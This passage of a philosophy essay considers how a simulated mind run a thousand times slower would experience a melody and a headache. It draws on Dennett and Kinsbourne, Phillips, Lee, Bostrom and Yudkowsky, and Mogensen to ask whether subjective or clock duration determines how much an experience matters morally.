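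The other accounts avoid the problem only if they set no limit in clock time. If an atomist claimed that an atom of experience must be complete within a tenth of a second, the slowed listener would have no atoms of experience. Tononi and Koch put the length of a single experience at about a tenth of a second. But in integrated information theory the grain of time stretches with the system, so that figure should grow to about 100 seconds in a physical system that slows down a thousandfold.

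### The time of representing and the time represented

*Time and the Observer* (Dennett and Kinsbourne, 1992) distinguishes when the brain represents an event from when it represents the event as happening. The sentence "Ann sat down after Bill arrived" mentions Ann first but represents Bill's arrival as earlier. A brain could likewise represent C as coming before D without finishing its work on C first, as long as it has the result in time to act on it.

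Dennett and Kinsbourne give the example of an experiment in which a red spot appears for 150 milliseconds and, after a gap of 50 milliseconds, a green spot appears nearby. People report seeing a single spot that moves across and turns green about halfway. But the brain has no information about the green spot until it appears. The brain might delay the whole experience until then, or the person might first experience two separate spots, and the brain might immediately replace that memory with one of a moving spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that there is no fact about which of these happens, because there is no single point in the brain at which information becomes conscious.

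If the simulated listener watches these spots in the slowed run, the gap between them lasts 50 seconds, but she still reports one moving spot. On Dennett and Kinsbourne's view, the period in which there is no fact about exactly what she is experiencing grows from a fraction of a second to several minutes. In two minutes she does only as much processing as a normal brain does in 0.12 seconds, though someone watching the computer may feel that there must be a fact about whether she was seeing green two minutes ago.

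The distinction also answers the objection that, in the slowed melody, 500 seconds of processing can't be an experience of half a second of music. The processing takes 500 seconds but represents half a second. Retentionalists and atomists can readily accept this answer. Lee notes that atomism lets the brain present two events in one order and revise the order a moment later. The answer is harder to accept for someone who thinks that an experience of a duration must itself last that long.

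### How long the melody feels

In *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, Phillips (2013) defends a view he calls naive, on which if we hear a note last for a certain time, our experience of it lasts for a matching time. An obvious counterexample is a climber who falls for one second and reports that it seemed like ten. Her experience can't have lasted ten seconds, since she might have been unconscious as soon as she landed.

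Phillips replies that we perceive how long events last only relative to one another and to our own thinking, imagining and remembering. During her fall, the climber has far more thoughts than she would normally have in a second. Survivors of such accidents often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. In one set of interviews with people who had believed they were about to die, 78 percent reported that the passage of time changed and 68 percent that their thoughts sped up. Phillips thinks both reports express the same relative experience. The world seems slow if people assume that their thoughts are moving at the normal rate, and their thoughts seem fast if they assume that the world is.

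On this proposal, the felt length of an event depends on how much mental activity goes with it:

amount of activity = rate of activity × duration of the event

In the slowed simulation, the listener thinks at a thousandth of her normal rate and a phrase lasts a thousand times as long, so she does the same amount of thinking during it. If she has 20 thoughts during a ten-second phrase at normal speed, she also has 20 during that phrase in the slowed run, and it feels equally long.

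Phillips applies the same reasoning to Speeded-Up Earth, Christopher Peacocke's example in which everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips concludes that a man there and his counterpart on our Earth have identical experiences of duration. Peacocke uses the example to argue the opposite. Chalmers, in his reply to Peacocke, was sympathetic to the idea that experience represents relative times rather than absolute ones.

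Phillips also reports, without explaining it, Lee's warning that gradual speeding up needs more careful thought. A case in which the listener and the notes she hears slow down together suggests a reason. Suppose that the simulation is slowing down while she hears two equal notes, so that the first takes 250 seconds by the clock and the second takes 300. She hears them as equal. The same amount of mental activity accompanies each note, so Phillips's proposal gives the right result if she compares the notes with her thoughts. But the notes differ in clock duration, and so do her experiences of them. To keep his claim that experiences match the durations they present, Phillips would have to measure both by the system's own processes, as the extensionalist did with the specious present.

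Lee objects more generally that mental activity doesn't by itself produce any experience of duration. A person could have a rapid stream of thoughts and no sense of how long anything takes, unless some mechanism uses the thoughts to keep time. This seems right, but it doesn't change the case of the slowed listener, because any such mechanism slows down too.

Mogensen worries that mental activity has no natural unit. Asking whether a bat or a person has more mental activity in a minute may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This is a serious problem for comparing different kinds of minds, but not for comparing two runs of the same simulation, which contain the same thoughts however we count them.

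The main rival to Phillips's theory is that the brain has an internal clock, which produces pulses, counts them and compares the total with a remembered standard. If the clock produces ten pulses per simulated second, a three-second phrase gets 30 pulses at either speed, and the remembered standard is the same, so the phrase should seem equally long. Both theories can also explain an effect of fever. In the 1930s Hudson Hoagland found that events seemed to take longer to his wife when her temperature rose, which would make sense if her thoughts or her internal clock sped up and the world did not.

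Lee argues against the idea that experiences have a felt length built into them, as if consciousness had its own inner time that could stretch or shrink. If it did, an illusion that stretched sounds should also stretch everything seen at that moment. An unexpected sound that interrupts a series of identical ones seems to last longer than they do, but a light flickering at the same time doesn't seem to flicker more slowly.

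Lee concludes that a long experience has a felt length only in the sense that it seems, looking back, to have taken a certain time. On this view too, the slowed listener's song feels normal, since she looks back on it with the same impression of its length. He adds that we do not feel the rate at which experience passes. One person could watch a film in two hours while someone whose mind runs twice as fast watches it in one, and their experiences could match at every point.

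### A clock on the wall

The slowed listener would notice her speed if she could see something that hadn't slowed down. If the engineer put a live picture of an ordinary clock on the wall of her simulated room, its second hand would be a blur, going round every 0.06 seconds of her time. The hour hand would go round every 43 seconds, about as fast as a normal second hand, and would complete just over four turns during a three-minute song.

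She can work out that the song took 50 hours, but it still sounds like a three-minute song. She may now judge that the clock is fast or that she is slow, depending on which of Phillips's two assumptions she makes. Like the rats with a cooled striatum, she is using a slow internal process to measure an external interval. James imagined a creature in her position, which gets only a thousandth of our sensations in a given time, and said the sun would cross its sky like a meteor.

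Like Ann's twin in a normal-speed world, she now has a different isomorph, a normal-speed listener whose wall clock runs a thousand times too fast. This listener presumably finds the clock strange but the music ordinary.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describe the opposite case, a mind that runs faster, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A simulated person who runs a thousand times faster than a brain watches someone drop a coffee mug. She finishes the newspaper and sends a few emails while it falls, because one second outside is about 17 minutes to her. They distinguish this from a mistaken sense of time. A stimulant may make it seem that more time has passed, but it probably doesn't much change the speed of the brain's basic computations.

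### Whether subjective duration is what counts

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask how long a simulated criminal should spend in prison. If she runs a thousand times faster than a brain, a four-year sentence by the clock is 4,000 years to her, while four years of her own time are over in a day and a half. They suggest, without arguing for it, the principle that where the duration of an experience matters in itself, subjective duration is what counts.

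By this principle, a headache that lasts one minute of simulated time is about as bad for the slowed listener as a one-minute headache is for an ordinary person, although it lasts almost 17 hours by the clock. If a doctor can help only one of them immediately and the other has to wait an hour, the doctor should help the ordinary person first, because the hour is only 3.6 seconds of simulated time for the slowed listener.

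Mogensen doesn't find it obvious, as many people do, that a pain's subjective duration matters in itself, because he can't find an account of subjective duration on which it would. Subjective duration has to be how long the pain feels, not how long the sufferer believes it lasted, since someone in pain for six minutes is no better off for thinking it was five. But if how long it feels depends on how fast her thoughts run compared with outside events, as Phillips proposes, Mogensen sees no reason why that comparison alone should make the pain worse.

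Mogensen also considers Carla Merino-Rajme's theory that experience comes in separate frames, each of which fills one specious present and feels one unit long. The slowed headache has as many frames as the normal one, so the theory implies that it feels equally long. Mogensen accepts that human experience may work like this but doubts that the number of frames determines how bad a pain is. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and there would be no sensible way to count its frames. If each unbroken stretch counted as one frame, eight unbroken hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

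More frames could make a pain worse if there were moments of unconsciousness between them. Suppose that each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap lasts y. Packing the frames together until the gaps disappear multiplies the time in pain by at most

(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If frames and gaps both last 50 milliseconds, filling the gaps can at most double the pain. It couldn't make an hour of pain a million times worse for a digital mind that runs a million times faster than a brain, unless that mind would otherwise be unconscious almost all the time. Even then, the pain would be worse because it fills more clock time.

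The case for subjective duration often rests on a thought experiment about simulations. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman called Simone. After her death, people simulate her whole life at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, and many people conclude that every run is equally good for the person living it.

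Mogensen answers with the example of the constant pains of one and two seconds. They also match at every moment, but the longer one is worse. The comparison with Simone isn't exact, because if the two pains occur in brains that run at the same speed, the longer one involves twice as much processing, whereas all of Simone's runs involve the same amount. So one can consistently say that the two-second pain is worse and that the slow run isn't. But anyone who says this needs a reason to measure pain by processing, and Lee's objection to Phillips suggests that processing isn't the same thing as felt duration.

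In an online discussion of the paper, a reader called Michael imagined two identical brains that undergo the same events, one at twice the speed of the other. He said that any plausible theory should give their experiences the same value. Mogensen replied by repeating his view that a model that leaves out time is incomplete. When Michael asked what observation such a model fails to explain, Mogensen could name only the fact that experience unfolds in time, which left the disagreement mostly unresolved. Mogensen also said that he was rejecting one bad argument for Michael's conclusion, not the conclusion itself.

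Another argument for subjective duration compares it with intensity. How much an electric shock matters depends on how intense the pain feels, not how strong the current is, so perhaps it also depends on how long the pain feels, not how long it lasts. Mogensen replies in *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* that when someone touches a hot stove, the time her hand stays on it corresponds to the stove's temperature, and the time the pain lasts, which we can measure by the clock, corresponds to the pain's intensity. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a later response to his paper, also finds the comparison inadequate. It objects that the comparison ignores the idea that time matters because it measures how much of an experience there is, and that the comparison seems relevant only if well-being consists of pleasure and pain.

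Mogensen finds the view that clock time is the right measure more plausible than it first appears, but he doesn't conclude that it is correct. He also gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration matters in itself. He puts the probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a morally important way at 10 to 30 percent, compared with Jason Schukraft's 2020 estimate of 70 percent. He would give less weight than others do to small, quick animals and fast digital minds, and more to slow animals such as the leatherback turtle.

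A comment on Mogensen's summary raises a difficulty for measuring the slowed listener's headache in external time. Lowering a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between steps without slowing the signals inside it. The comment compares this wait to a period of unconsciousness, which doesn't make a pain any worse.

Suppose that a step normally takes one nanosecond and that signals move for half of it. At a thousandth of the speed, a step takes 1,000 nanoseconds, but the signals still move for only half a nanosecond. If the listener is in pain only while signals are moving, her headache takes up the same total clock time as it did at normal speed. If she is in pain for as long as the memory holds the relevant state, it takes up a thousand times as much. In that case, if an engineer stopped the machine in the middle of the headache on Friday and restarted it on Monday, the listener would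 be in pain all weekend.

Mogensen's paper is compatible with both answers, since it allows that consciousness might hold its content from one update to the next, as a screen does, or might have gaps between updates. So we can't tell how long the headache lasts in clock time until we know which physical events in the machine are the pain. In simulated time, it lasts one minute whichever events those are.
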